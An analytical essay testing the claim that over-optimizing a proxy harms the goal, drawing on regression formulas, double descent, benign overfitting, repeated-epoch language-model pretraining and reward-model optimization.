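# Whether over-optimizing a proxy harms the goal regardless of the goal, the proxy and the model architecture

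## What the claim says and what would count against it

Over-optimization happens when a machine-learning system keeps improving on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for its developers' goal, while getting worse at the goal itself. Proxies are hard to avoid. A developer who wants a program to label new photographs correctly has to train it on old ones, and a company that wants a chatbot to give helpful answers often trains it to score well with a second program that predicts which answers people will prefer.

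The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Both versions are about the measure and leave open what happens to the goal. In *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that the goal itself gets worse if one optimizes the proxy hard enough, almost regardless of the goal, the proxy and the model.

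### Sohl-Dickstein's argument

His running example is an image classifier. The goal is accuracy on a standard set of test images, which the researcher may not use for training. The proxy differs from this goal in two ways. Training uses a different set of images, and it replaces accuracy with cross-entropy loss, a penalty that shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right label. The replacement is needed because accuracy is not differentiable, so the usual training method has no slope to follow.

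At first the proxy and the goal improve together, because they are similar. Once the optimizer has exhausted the useful part of that similarity, the goal stops improving while the proxy continues to. Sohl-Dickstein reads Goodhart's law as covering these two stages. With further optimization the goal often gets worse, sometimes without limit, and he calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law. He describes it as extremely general in machine learning and writes that it "mostly doesn't matter what our goal and proxy are", or which network architecture we use.

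He offers no proof of this. The links behind the words "extremely general phenomenon" lead to two sets of university lecture slides and a literature search for "overfitting", which means fitting a model too closely to its training data. He also lists social examples, such as schools that teach to the test, which he says may be facile.

In the essay's third footnote, Sohl-Dickstein admits that the sentence about generality glosses over "a lot of variation". He notes that a subfield studies how overfitting differs between models with too few parameters for their data, models with about enough, and models with far more than enough. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022), for example, finds that fitting the training data perfectly harms many neural networks in practical use but doesn't ruin them. Sohl-Dickstein still says that his core observation, that the target improves for a while and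 then gets worse, holds broadly.

### Four things that can happen to the goal

Imagine a classifier that sorts images into ten kinds. Before training it guesses, and labels about 10% of new images correctly. As training drives the proxy up, accuracy on new images can behave in four ways (the figures are invented):

- The gap widens. Accuracy on the training images climbs from 80% to 99%, and accuracy on new images climbs from 78% to 85%.
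- The goal stops improving. Accuracy on new images stays at 85% however long training continues.
- The goal declines from its peak. Accuracy on new images reaches 85% and then drops to 70%.
- The goal declines below its start. Accuracy on new images ends under 10%, worse than guessing.

A widening gap between the proxy score and the goal does no harm by itself. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise that raises the score, so the goal predictably falls short of the score, but it is still higher than it would be without selection. Similarly, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the best predictive models often do far better on their training data than on other data, and this gap matters only when it makes it harder to lower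 the error on other data.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives an example of a goal that stops improving. The goal G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the proxy is M = G + ξ, where the error ξ exceeds x with probability e^(−λx). Selection keeps only the candidates whose proxy score is above some threshold m greater than 1. A candidate with goal value g passes with probability e^(−λ(m−g)) = e^(−λm) × e^(λg). Only the first factor depends on m, and it is the same for all candidates, so raising the threshold removes good and bad candidates in equal proportion. With λ = 10, selection raises the average goal value from 0.5 to about 0.9, and raising the threshold further doesn't change it.

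Whether value ends below its starting point or only below its peak can depend on where optimization starts. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which value is the sum of two features, x and y (happiness and beauty, say). Neither can go below zero, resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. Maximizing the proxy always ends at y = 0 with a value of about 4.25. With the same goal, proxy and constraints, someone who starts at x = y = 3, with value 6, ends up worse off, while someone who starts at x = y = 2, with value 4, ends up slightly better off. Suppose the optimizer raises x alone for as long as resources allow and only then sacrifices y. Value rises from 6 to about 6.6 in the first case and from 4 to 6 in the second, then falls to about 4.25 in both.

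The blog post *Constructing Goodhart* makes a similar argument. It looks for a model in which optimizing a close proxy for the goal gives worse results than not optimizing at all, and finds this "surprisingly non-trivial" to build. It proposes that real systems have usually been optimized somewhat already, so improving one measure worsens another. By this reasoning, a language model that writes well before this optimization begins has much more room to get worse than an untrained classifier, which starts at chance.

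In the main text, Sohl-Dickstein claims that the goal will grow "much worse than if you had done nothing at all". In the footnote, he defends only a rise followed by a fall. The classifier that peaks at 85% and drops to 70% agrees with the footnote and contradicts the main text. The fairest reading is that he would stand behind the claim of a decline from the peak. Any claim of a fall below the starting point needs separate evidence. Small declines should also be interpreted with care, because a test set gives only an estimate of performance on all possible data. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists noise in the test set, reuse of the data and shifts in the distribution among the effects that people miss when they forget this.

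Authors differ on what makes a Goodhart effect "strong." El-Mhamdi and Hoang, like *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), call the effect strong when further optimization lowers the goal from its peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use the word only when the goal falls to its minimum. They call the effect "weak" when the goal's average stays below its maximum, whether it levels off or falls part of the way. A theorem about strong Goodhart effects may therefore not apply to the outcome Sohl-Dickstein had in mind.

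### How overfitting relates to Goodhart's law

Sohl-Dickstein treats overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law because training turns a measure, the training loss, into a target, and after a while the loss no longer tracks performance on new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang express the same idea mathematically. Their goal is a model's average performance over the whole distribution of data, their proxy is its average performance over a finite training sample, and the error is the difference between the two.

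In another footnote, however, he says that the strong version is not just overfitting. By overfitting he means that performance on the proxy becomes better than performance on the goal, and this gap can widen without performance on the goal getting worse. He rejects a related explanation, the "optimizer's curse", for the same reason. The curse is the tendency of the best-scoring option among many to have an inflated score. He argues that this explains why the gap grows, but not why performance on the goal would get worse in absolute terms.

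Not everyone uses "overfitting" as he does. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) quotes an older definition close to his, prediction error in excess of training error, and objects that the recent literature on "benign overfitting" applies the word to any model that fits its training data perfectly. *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) uses the word in two senses within a page. It measures overfitting as validation loss (loss on data held out from training) minus training loss, then presents a graph of rising validation loss as typical. Saying that a model overfits therefore doesn't establish whether its performance on the goal declined. Once training error reaches zero, however, the gap between training error and error on new data equals the error on new data, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, so from then on a wider gap means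 worse performance on the goal.

Some critics object that Goodhart's law is broader than overfitting, because its standard examples include people who set out to beat the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect. The regressional kind is the selection for noise described above. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the intervention breaks the link between them, as when a teacher changes the grades. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. Their example is the story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

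A fixed training set does not include anyone who changes their behavior to exploit the proxy, as people do in the story of cobras bred for a bounty. This difference matters most for Sohl-Dickstein's social examples, in which schools and paid researchers respond to incentives, because overfitting curves are poor evidence of how such people will behave. Remedies for overfitting may not transfer either. In the discussion under *Constructing Goodhart*, one participant accepts overfitting as an instance of the problem but replies that most remedies for it do not help a badly managed factory. This objection does not refute the claim about machine learning, since adversaries who exploit the proxy would be more likely to cause further declines in the goal than to prevent them. But much of the evidence does not include such adversaries. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used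 models too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and warns that its results may not hold for models that can.

### What "doesn't matter" and "mostly" commit him to

The claim that the goal, the proxy and the architecture do not matter could mean three things. Independence of occurrence means that performance on the goal eventually declines whichever ones a developer picks. Independence of shape means that the curves of goal performance against optimization follow one formula in every setting. Independence of position and depth means that performance always peaks after the same amount of optimization and then falls equally far. The shape could be general even if the position is not, because a single formula might fit every model with constants that differ between models.

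Sohl-Dickstein's claim requires only that over-optimizing a proxy harms the goal whatever the goal, proxy and architecture, not that the harm always starts at the same point or is equally severe. The variation he concedes is hard to square with a fixed starting point and severity, and he proposes no common formula. His advice on remedies fits this reading. He rates early stopping, which means monitoring validation loss and halting training when it starts to worsen, as the most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. If the loss always started to worsen at the same point, a developer could stop there without monitoring it.

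Sohl-Dickstein's "mostly" makes this a claim about proportions, but he does not say which population of goals, proxies and models he is counting over. A single setting in which the goal never declines would not refute him, and another curve that rises and then falls would add little support, because a sceptic who thinks declines need special conditions also expects plenty of such curves. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a factor that determines whether the goal declines, in settings common enough to make "mostly" hard to maintain. Results from simple models already suggest that such factors exist. According to *Constructing Goodhart*, when a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, more optimization still improves the goal on average. Sohl-Dickstein also allows for one such factor, model size, since he lists much larger models among the remedies and supports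 this with a toy experiment on three sizes.

His law also applies only when someone optimizes the measure effectively. Whenever the goal failed to decline, a defender could say that the optimization was too weak, and then no observation would count against the claim. Experimenters therefore need to measure optimization pressure independently of what happens to the goal.

### Applying pressure and measuring it

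For a classifier, counting training steps is enough. Much of the later evidence comes from language models, where the proxy is often a reward model. To build one, developers show judges pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer the judges prefer, and train a network to give that answer the higher score. The network then replaces the judges, but it was trained on a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong, and an optimizer can find answers whose scores are too high.

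In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model gives each one a proxy score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more probable. In best-of-n, the model writes n answers to the same question and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the weights. A larger n means more optimization pressure.

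Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the initial model's, which puts both methods on one scale. It is the average of ln(p/q) over the answers that the optimized model gives, where p is an answer's probability under that model and q is its probability under the initial one, and it is measured in nats. If the initial model gave a certain answer one time in a hundred and the optimized model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Two methods can produce the same KL divergence while moving a model towards quite different answers.

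Architecture is the hardest part of the claim to test. A clean test would optimize two network designs against the same proxy, keeping the number of parameters, the pretraining (the initial training on a large general body of data) and the training objective the same. Experimenters seldom vary architecture alone. Language models from different developers usually differ in size, pretraining and often objective as well as design, while models from one family differ in size but have much the same design. If performance on the goal declines in all of these models, that is some evidence that the decline does not depend on one design, but a difference in where the decline begins could come from any of the things that changed.

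## Training on a finite sample and the role of model capacity

Linear regression is simple enough that one formula describes the whole course of over-optimization. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error on a sample of n examples. This training error is the proxy. The goal is to bring the weights close to the true ones, which give the best predictions on new examples. Each outcome in the sample includes random noise with variance s², so the weights that fit the sample best differ from the true weights.

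### The error in one direction

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) derives the error for gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow splits the problem into separate directions, each a fixed combination of features, and training in one direction does not affect the others. The eigenvalue L of a direction measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The true weight along the direction is b, and the signal strength is b². The best-fitting weight varies around b with variance v = s²/(nL), where s² is the noise variance and n is the number of training examples. More noise therefore raises v, while more examples or more varied inputs lower it.

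Training starts from a weight of zero and moves towards the best-fitting weight. By time t it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−Lt) of the distance. The model still lacks a fraction e^(−Lt) of the true weight, which adds e^(−2Lt)b² to the squared error. It has also absorbed a fraction 1 − e^(−Lt) of the noise, which adds (1 − e^(−Lt))²v. The expected error is the sum of the two:

E(t) = e^(−2Lt)b² + (1 − e^(−Lt))²v

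The first term falls throughout training and the second rises. The expected error starts at b² and ends at v. Setting its slope to zero puts the minimum at t = (1/L) ln(1 + b²/v), where the error is b²v/(b² + v). If there is both signal and noise, this is smaller than both b² and v, so the expected error reaches its minimum before training converges and then rises, while the training error keeps falling. Without noise, the expected error falls to zero and never rises.

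The turn is general, but its depth is not. The final error is 1 + v/b² times the best error, so the ratio of noise to signal determines how much harm the extra training does. Take b² = 1:

- With v = 0.1, the error falls from 1 to 0.091 and ends at 0.1, a rise that few experimenters would notice.
- With v = 4, the error falls from 1 to 0.8 and ends at 4, four times as bad as before training.

In the second case, performance on the goal falls below its starting level, as Sohl-Dickstein predicts in the main text. Both cases have the same goal, proxy, model and training method, and differ only in how noisy or plentiful the data are.

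The formula gives the average over many possible samples, so even in this simplest case, a decline is not guaranteed in any single sample. If the noise puts the best-fitting weight between zero and the true weight, training moves the weight closer to the true weight throughout, and the error never rises. With b² = 1 and normally distributed noise, this happens in about half of all samples when v = 0.1 and in about a fifth when v = 4.

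Real training takes steps of finite size. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) analyzes that case and again finds that the error from missing signal shrinks during training while the error from fitted noise grows. It proves that early stopping helps under many common step-size schedules, whatever the input distribution, but does not help under some others.

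A penalty on large weights can prevent the expected error from rising during training. Ridge regression adds such a penalty, of strength μ, to the training objective, so that training converges to a fraction L/(L + μ) of the best-fitting weight. The expected error is lowest at a fraction b²/(b² + v), so if μ is at least s²/(nb²), training stops at or before that point and the expected error only falls. In the example with v = 4, a penalty of μ = 4L keeps the weight from passing a fifth of its best-fitting value, where the error is 0.8, however long training continues. Sonthalia and colleagues likewise proved that early stopping brings no benefit once the ridge penalty is strong enough.

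The penalty is part of what the optimizer minimizes, so the choice of proxy decides here whether the goal declines. A defender of Sohl-Dickstein could reply that the penalty is one of his own remedies, but adding it still changes the proxy.

Early stopping and the ridge penalty have much the same effect. Ali and colleagues proved that the error of gradient flow stopped at time t is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of 1/t. If the developer tunes each method as well as possible, the ratio of their average errors is at most 1.22.

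### Adding up many directions

A model learns many directions at once, and its total error is the sum of the errors in all of them. Training fits directions with large eigenvalues quickly, so their errors usually start rising early, while errors in directions with small eigenvalues start rising late. Eventually the error in every noisy direction is rising, so the total must be rising too. But this final rise can be too small or too late to see, and the total can also rise temporarily before then. Ali and colleagues remark that deriving the best stopping time for the total error appears difficult.

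Suppose s²/n = 0.01, and the model has a hundred fast directions and one slow one. Each fast direction has L = 1 and a signal of 0.01, which gives v = 0.01. The slow direction has L = 0.01 and a signal of 4, which gives v = 1. The total error then changes direction three times:

| Time | Total error | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | Training begins |
| 0.8 | 4.44 | The fast directions are near their best |
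| 3 | 4.67 | The fast directions have fitted their noise |
| 161 | 1.80 | The slow direction is at its best |
| End | 2.00 | All directions have fitted their noise |

A developer who stopped training when the error first rose would end with an error of 4.44 and miss the later low of 1.80. If we raise the signal in the slow direction from 4 to 100, the error in that direction falls fast enough to outweigh the early rise in the others. The total error then falls without interruption from 101 to 1.99 at about t = 460, before rising slowly to 2. Anyone who trained this model only until t = 300 would report that the goal never declined.

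When the error falls, rises and falls again during training, researchers call it "epoch-wise double descent" (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) showed that overlapping turns of this kind produce it in linear regression and in a two-layer network, and that rescaling the step sizes removes it. In the example with a slow signal of 4, making the steps a hundred times larger in the slow direction brings the turns together, so the total error falls once, to 1.43, and then rises to 2. The best error is lower than before, which agrees with the paper's experiments on two convolutional networks (a standard design for images), where adjusting the step sizes of different layers significantly improved early stopping. The final error is unchanged, so the error now rises further from its lowest point.

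### Changing the size of the model

Sohl-Dickstein attributes extreme overfitting to model capacity. He trained three models on the same ten data points, each mapping one number to another. The model with 4 parameters had too few to pass through all the points and gave a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters had just enough to pass through them, but only by swinging to extreme values elsewhere. The model with 10,000 parameters passed through all ten and stayed smooth in between. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a model's capacity roughly matches the complexity of the task, which he puts at a parameter count within "a few orders of magnitude" of the number of examples. That range arguably includes his largest model, which has a thousand parameters per data point.

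Linear regression gives exact numbers for the same effect. When a model has more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, and gradient flow from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squares, called the minimum-norm solution. If there are n examples and the p features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, noise with variance s² adds an average of s²p/(n − p − 1) to the final error when p is below n − 1, and s²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. With n = 100, the added error is about 1.02s² at p = 50, 98s² at p = 98 and 0.11s² at p = 1000.

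The peak comes from eigenvalues close to zero. When p is close to n, the sample hardly varies along some directions, so their eigenvalues L are close to zero and v = s²/(nL) becomes very large. When p is much larger than n, the sample varies substantially along every direction it covers, so each of those directions picks up little noise.

The noise is only part of the error. A hundred examples can reveal at most a hundred of a thousand directions, and the weights along the rest stay at zero, so the largest model misses 90% of the signal on average. This separate contribution is the bias. Suppose that the squared true weights add up to 10s² for each model, however many features it has. All three models then start with an error of 10s² and end as follows:

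| Features | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Final error | Average v divided by average b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02s² | 0 | 1.02s² | 0.10 |
| 98 | 98s² | 0 | 98s² | 9.8 |
| 1000 | 0.11s² | 9.00s² | 9.11s² | 0.11 |

The last column covers the directions that the sample reveals, and it shows that model size affects how far the error rises after its lowest point. The 98-feature model's final error is almost ten times its initial error. Stopping the 1,000-feature model's training at the best moment would lower its error only from 9.11s² to about 9.10s². Over-optimization barely harms this larger model, but the model also learns little. Large size improves accuracy only when the signal lies mostly in directions that a small sample can reveal.

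Comparing a single model's lowest error during training with its final error tests the claim that pushing a proxy eventually harms the goal. Model size matters to the claim because it changes how much the error rises, from about a tenth of a percent at 1,000 features to a very large amount at 98. A curve of final error against model size does not measure over-optimization. Every model with at least 100 features reaches zero training error here, so going from 100 features to 1,000 does not push the proxy any further. The larger model's lower final error therefore does not refute the claim, and the peak near 98 features does not by itself support it.

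### Double descent in neural networks

Error on new data often falls as models grow, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, where a model can only just fit its training data exactly, and falls again beyond it. Statistical physicists explained the peak in linear models in the early 1990s, but it became widely known only in 2019, when Belkin and colleagues demonstrated the pattern in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* and named it "double descent". According to *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), they found it in random-feature models (linear regression on randomly generated features), neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, and argued that it was general. Finding the peak in such different models is good evidence that it does not depend on one architecture, although they observed it by varying model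 size.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues extended the result to modern networks the same year in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained two kinds of convolutional network, including ResNet, on images. They also trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, on translation. In the image experiments, they replaced up to 20% of the training labels with random ones. The peak was most prominent with these noisy labels, which is consistent with the regression formula, where v grows in proportion to the noise. Some settings without added noise, including translation, also had a peak.

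They also tracked the error over single training runs, which is closer to Sohl-Dickstein's claim. On images with noisy labels, networks too small to fit the training set kept improving throughout training. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit it, improved and then got worse. Large networks improved, got worse and then improved again. The goal, the proxy and the basic design were the same in all three cases, so size alone determined whether performance on the goal declined and whether it recovered.

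Nakkiran and colleagues explained both kinds of double descent with one quantity, effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They proposed that this quantity grows with model size and training time, and that test error peaks when it is close to the number of training examples. Heckel and Yilmaz instead attribute the peak during training to parts of the network that learn at different speeds. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) supports their view with an account of features learned at different scales. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) derives a condition that the data and network must satisfy before a second descent can occur in two-layer linear networks, so a recovery, like a deep decline, is not guaranteed.

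Developers can often remove the peak. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* reports that stopping each model early removes it, and in regression a well-chosen penalty on the weights does too. The penalty works because an infinitely strong one leaves every weight at zero, so the best one can never give an error above the starting error. For the model with 98 features, that caps the error at 10s² instead of 98s².

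### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The second descent raised the question of how a model could fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Bartlett and colleagues answered it for minimum-norm regression. They call overfitting benign when the model fits every training example exactly, yet its error on new data approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows.

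For Bartlett and colleagues, whether overfitting is benign depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. When the directions are ranked from highest variance to lowest, the first k carry most of the signal and the rest form a long tail. The effective number of directions in the tail, R, is the square of their summed variances divided by the sum of their squared variances, which equals the actual number when the variances are all the same. With n examples and noise variance s², the harm from noise is of order s²(k/n + n/R). It is small when k is much smaller than n and R is much larger, because the model spreads the noise thinly over many directions that hardly affect its predictions. In the regression with 1,000 equal features, k is 0 and n/R is 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.11. That case is still not benign, because the signal is also spread over the tail and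 the model misses most of it. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also require the total variance of the inputs, divided by the largest variance in any one direction, to be small compared with n.

These conditions are strict. If the variance of the k-th direction shrinks as a power of k, overfitting is benign only when the variance shrinks almost exactly as 1/k, with a small logarithmic correction. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, by Mallinar and colleagues, calls overfitting tempered when the error settles at a finite level above the lowest possible one, and catastrophic when the error grows without limit as the sample grows. The paper studies kernel regression, a form of linear regression on a very large set of derived features. If the variances shrink as k^(−α), with α greater than 1, the error of a model that fits the data perfectly approaches α times the noise variance in the limit,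 so at α = 2 the error is twice the unavoidable minimum. If the variances shrink faster than any power, as they do for the popular Gaussian kernel on inputs of fixed dimension, overfitting is catastrophic.

Mallinar and colleagues later found that overfitting was tempered in neural networks trained until they fit noisy data perfectly, and benign in networks stopped early. The extra training therefore reduced accuracy, which supports the prediction of a decline from the peak. But a tempered decline is bounded, which contradicts the prediction that the goal will usually end up far below its start. In the benign case, the harm disappears as the sample grows, because the final error approaches the best error that any method could achieve.

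Whether overfitting does harm also depends on the data used to test the model. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* traces much of the surprise over benign overfitting to a change in how researchers evaluate models. Older textbooks often judged a model on fresh outcomes for the same inputs as in training. A model that fits the training data perfectly repeats the old noise at those inputs, so its squared error there is always 2s², twice the unavoidable amount. Overfitting can be benign only at new inputs, where the model need not repeat that noise.

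### Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

Developers have usually trained language models on so much text that most of it is used only once. Training loss, the proxy, then measures performance on text new to the model, so it stays close to the goal. But text may become scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold each year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Several groups have therefore trained models on repeated passes through a small, fixed body of text, which directly tests over-optimization.

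The proxy in these experiments is the loss on the repeated text, and the goal is a low loss on held-out text. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct token (a word or a fragment of one). A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a common vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

The groups compared two training objectives. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model learns to predict randomly hidden tokens from the visible text on both sides. Training hides different tokens on each pass, so the model seldom trains on exactly the same task twice.

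Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters. On 100 million tokens of text, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and further training raised the loss. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes, with no sign that its loss had started to rise. Kim and colleagues trained autoregressive models on 200 million tokens, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million. The table gives the number of passes that produced the lowest loss on held-out text and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step and works much like the ridge penalty.

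| Study | Objective | Parameters | Weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Autoregressive | Best of all sizes | 0.1 | 50 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Diffusion | Best of all sizes | 0.1 | 500 |
| Kim and colleagues | Autoregressive | 150M, 300M, 600M, 1.4B | 0.1 | 8, 8, 4, 4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Autoregressive | 150M, 300M, 600M, 1.4B | 0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 3.2 | 16, 16, 8, 8 |
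| Xu and colleagues | Autoregressive | 140M, 257M, 664M | 0.1 | 16, 8, 32 |
| Xu and colleagues | Autoregressive | 140M, 257M, 664M | 0.8, 1.6, 1.6 | 32, 16, 16 |
| Xu and colleagues | Diffusion | 140M, 257M, 664M | 0.1 | 789, 483, 141 |

The autoregressive figures come from separate runs of different planned lengths, because each run lowers its step size on a schedule that finishes when training does. Xu and colleagues got their diffusion figures by checking a single run after every pass through the data.

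Diffusion models' loss on held-out text also starts to rise eventually, but later. In Xu and colleagues' test, the two smaller diffusion models reached their lowest loss close to the end of runs of 800 and 500 passes, so the rise may not have started yet. The largest reached its lowest loss after 141 of 500 passes. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained diffusion models for up to 1,000 passes and found that the loss eventually rose when the model was large enough and the text scarce enough, although accuracy on other tests could keep improving for much longer. The rise started sooner in larger models and later when there was more text. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore probably saw no decline in their diffusion runs because their training budget was limited.

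These comparisons do not isolate architecture, because Prabhudesai and colleagues used the same transformer backbone for both kinds of model. They changed the prediction task and, with it, the attention mask, which determines whether the network can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. The large difference in the turning point therefore comes mainly from the training objective. In a further experiment that supports this, they trained autoregressive models on the same text with its tokens in several orders. This delayed the decline, and with 16 orders the loss after 100 passes came close to the diffusion models' loss. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) combines both objectives in one network and reports overfitting once the autoregressive part exceeds about 32 repetitions.

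Ni and colleagues came closer to varying the architecture alone. They compared ordinary autoregressive models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Over 96 passes through one billion tokens of text, both designs improved for only the first few passes and then stalled or overfitted. Increasing the parameters from 1 billion to 8 billion made results worse in both designs, and the mixture-of-experts model did worst.

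Weight decay mattered as much as the choice between autoregression and diffusion. Kim and colleagues found that, at the customary weight decay of 0.1, their 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than their 600-million-parameter model, even after they tuned the step size and number of passes for each. With weight decay 8 to 32 times stronger, every increase in size lowered the loss. The best runs still stopped at 16 or 8 passes, and doubling that number did not help. In regression, the penalty needed to keep the error from turning back up is s²/(nb²), which is larger where the signal is weaker, so a single strength of weight decay may be too weak for some of what a network learns and too strong for the rest.

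Strong weight decay also removed most of diffusion's advantage. In Xu and colleagues' models with 257 million parameters, the autoregressive loss fell from 3.88 to 3.42 and the diffusion loss from 3.60 to 3.48. The autoregressive drop overstates the effect of weight decay, because the researchers also retuned the step size and number of passes for those models but changed only the weight decay for diffusion. The final losses are too close to rank the two kinds of model, since a diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss. Still, Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that weak regularization of the autoregressive models explains most of the gap that others had reported.

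Researchers disagree about whether random masking explains the rest. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding some of the input from autoregressive models, or randomly dropping parts of their attention, did not improve the loss. Ni and colleagues found that modest masking and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) helped but did not close the gap. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes diffusion's efficiency mainly to the random dropping of tokens and reports that autoregressive models can match it with dropout and weight decay. Xu and colleagues' test is the most informative because it starts from a well-regularized model. Adding masked copies of the text to the training of a 1.4-billion-parameter autoregressive model lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, a consistent but small gain.

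The declines can be large. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an autoregressive model reached its lowest loss, 4.015, after 16 of 100 passes. The loss then rose for the rest of the run and ended well above its level after a single pass. This is a decline from peak performance, but the final model may still have been better than the untrained one, since a model learns a great deal in its first pass.

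An earlier formula for repeated text, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), could not represent such a decline, because in it each repetition is worth less than the one before but never does harm. According to Kim and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the discrepancy and, when fitting the formula, left out most of the runs that overfitted. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting. Repetition still helps the model learn, but each further pass does more damage than the last, and doubling the ratio of the model's size to its text more than doubles the damage. As in the gradient-flow formula, a benefit and a harm grow together. But under gradient flow the late rise slows and levels off at v, while this penalty keeps accelerating over the range the researchers measured.

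Training a model past its own best point can be useful when its predictions are averaged with those of other models. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. The best recipe for large groups used twice as many passes over the text and half as much weight decay as the best recipe for a single model. Each member was more overfitted than is ideal for a model used alone, but the estimated loss of a group of unlimited size fell from 3.34 to 3.27. They suggest that separately trained models pick up different features of the text, so the average benefits from what each has learned.

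## One training run judged by different goals

The experiments on repeated text judged language models by their loss on held-out text. Most users care more about whether a model gives the right answer, and a model can get worse by one of these measures while getting better by the other during the same training run. For a simple kind of classifier, the reason can be derived mathematically.

### Loss and accuracy on separable data

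Logistic regression sorts examples into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of each example's features. Let u be this sum, with its sign flipped for examples of the negative class. u is positive when the model picks the right class, and larger the more confident the model is in that class. The loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−u)). A training set is linearly separable if some set of weights makes u positive for every example.

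On separable data, the training loss has no minimum, because once every u is positive, doubling the weights doubles every u and lowers the loss on every example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow under gradient descent. A model with one weight and one training example, whose only feature equals 1, shows the rate. When u is large, the loss and the size of its slope are both about e^(−u), so u grows at a rate of about e^(−u). The solution is u = ln t, because ln t grows at a rate of 1/t and e^(−ln t) is also 1/t. The weight therefore grows like ln t, and the training loss falls like 1/t.

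With many examples, the ones with the smallest u come to dominate the slope, because e^(−u) shrinks much faster for the others. These examples are closest to the boundary between the classes, and training gradually turns the boundary until it is as far from them as possible. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights after t steps equal w ln t plus a remainder, where w is the shortest set of weights that gives every training example a u of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded, so the length of the weights grows forever while their direction approaches that of w.

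The predicted class depends only on the direction, so accuracy settles too, but the loss on new data does not. Suppose the final direction puts a test example on the wrong side of the boundary, so that w gives it a u of −0.5. After t steps its u is about −0.5 ln t, and its loss is about 0.5 ln t. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the training loss falls about a thousandfold, while the loss on this example doubles from about 3.5 to 6.9. The model mislabels the example both times, so accuracy does not change.

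One such example is enough to make the average test loss grow without limit. When the goal is a low loss, this supports Sohl-Dickstein's remark that the goal will often "diverge towards infinity". In his own running example, the goal is accuracy, which can't diverge because it lies between 0 and 100%.

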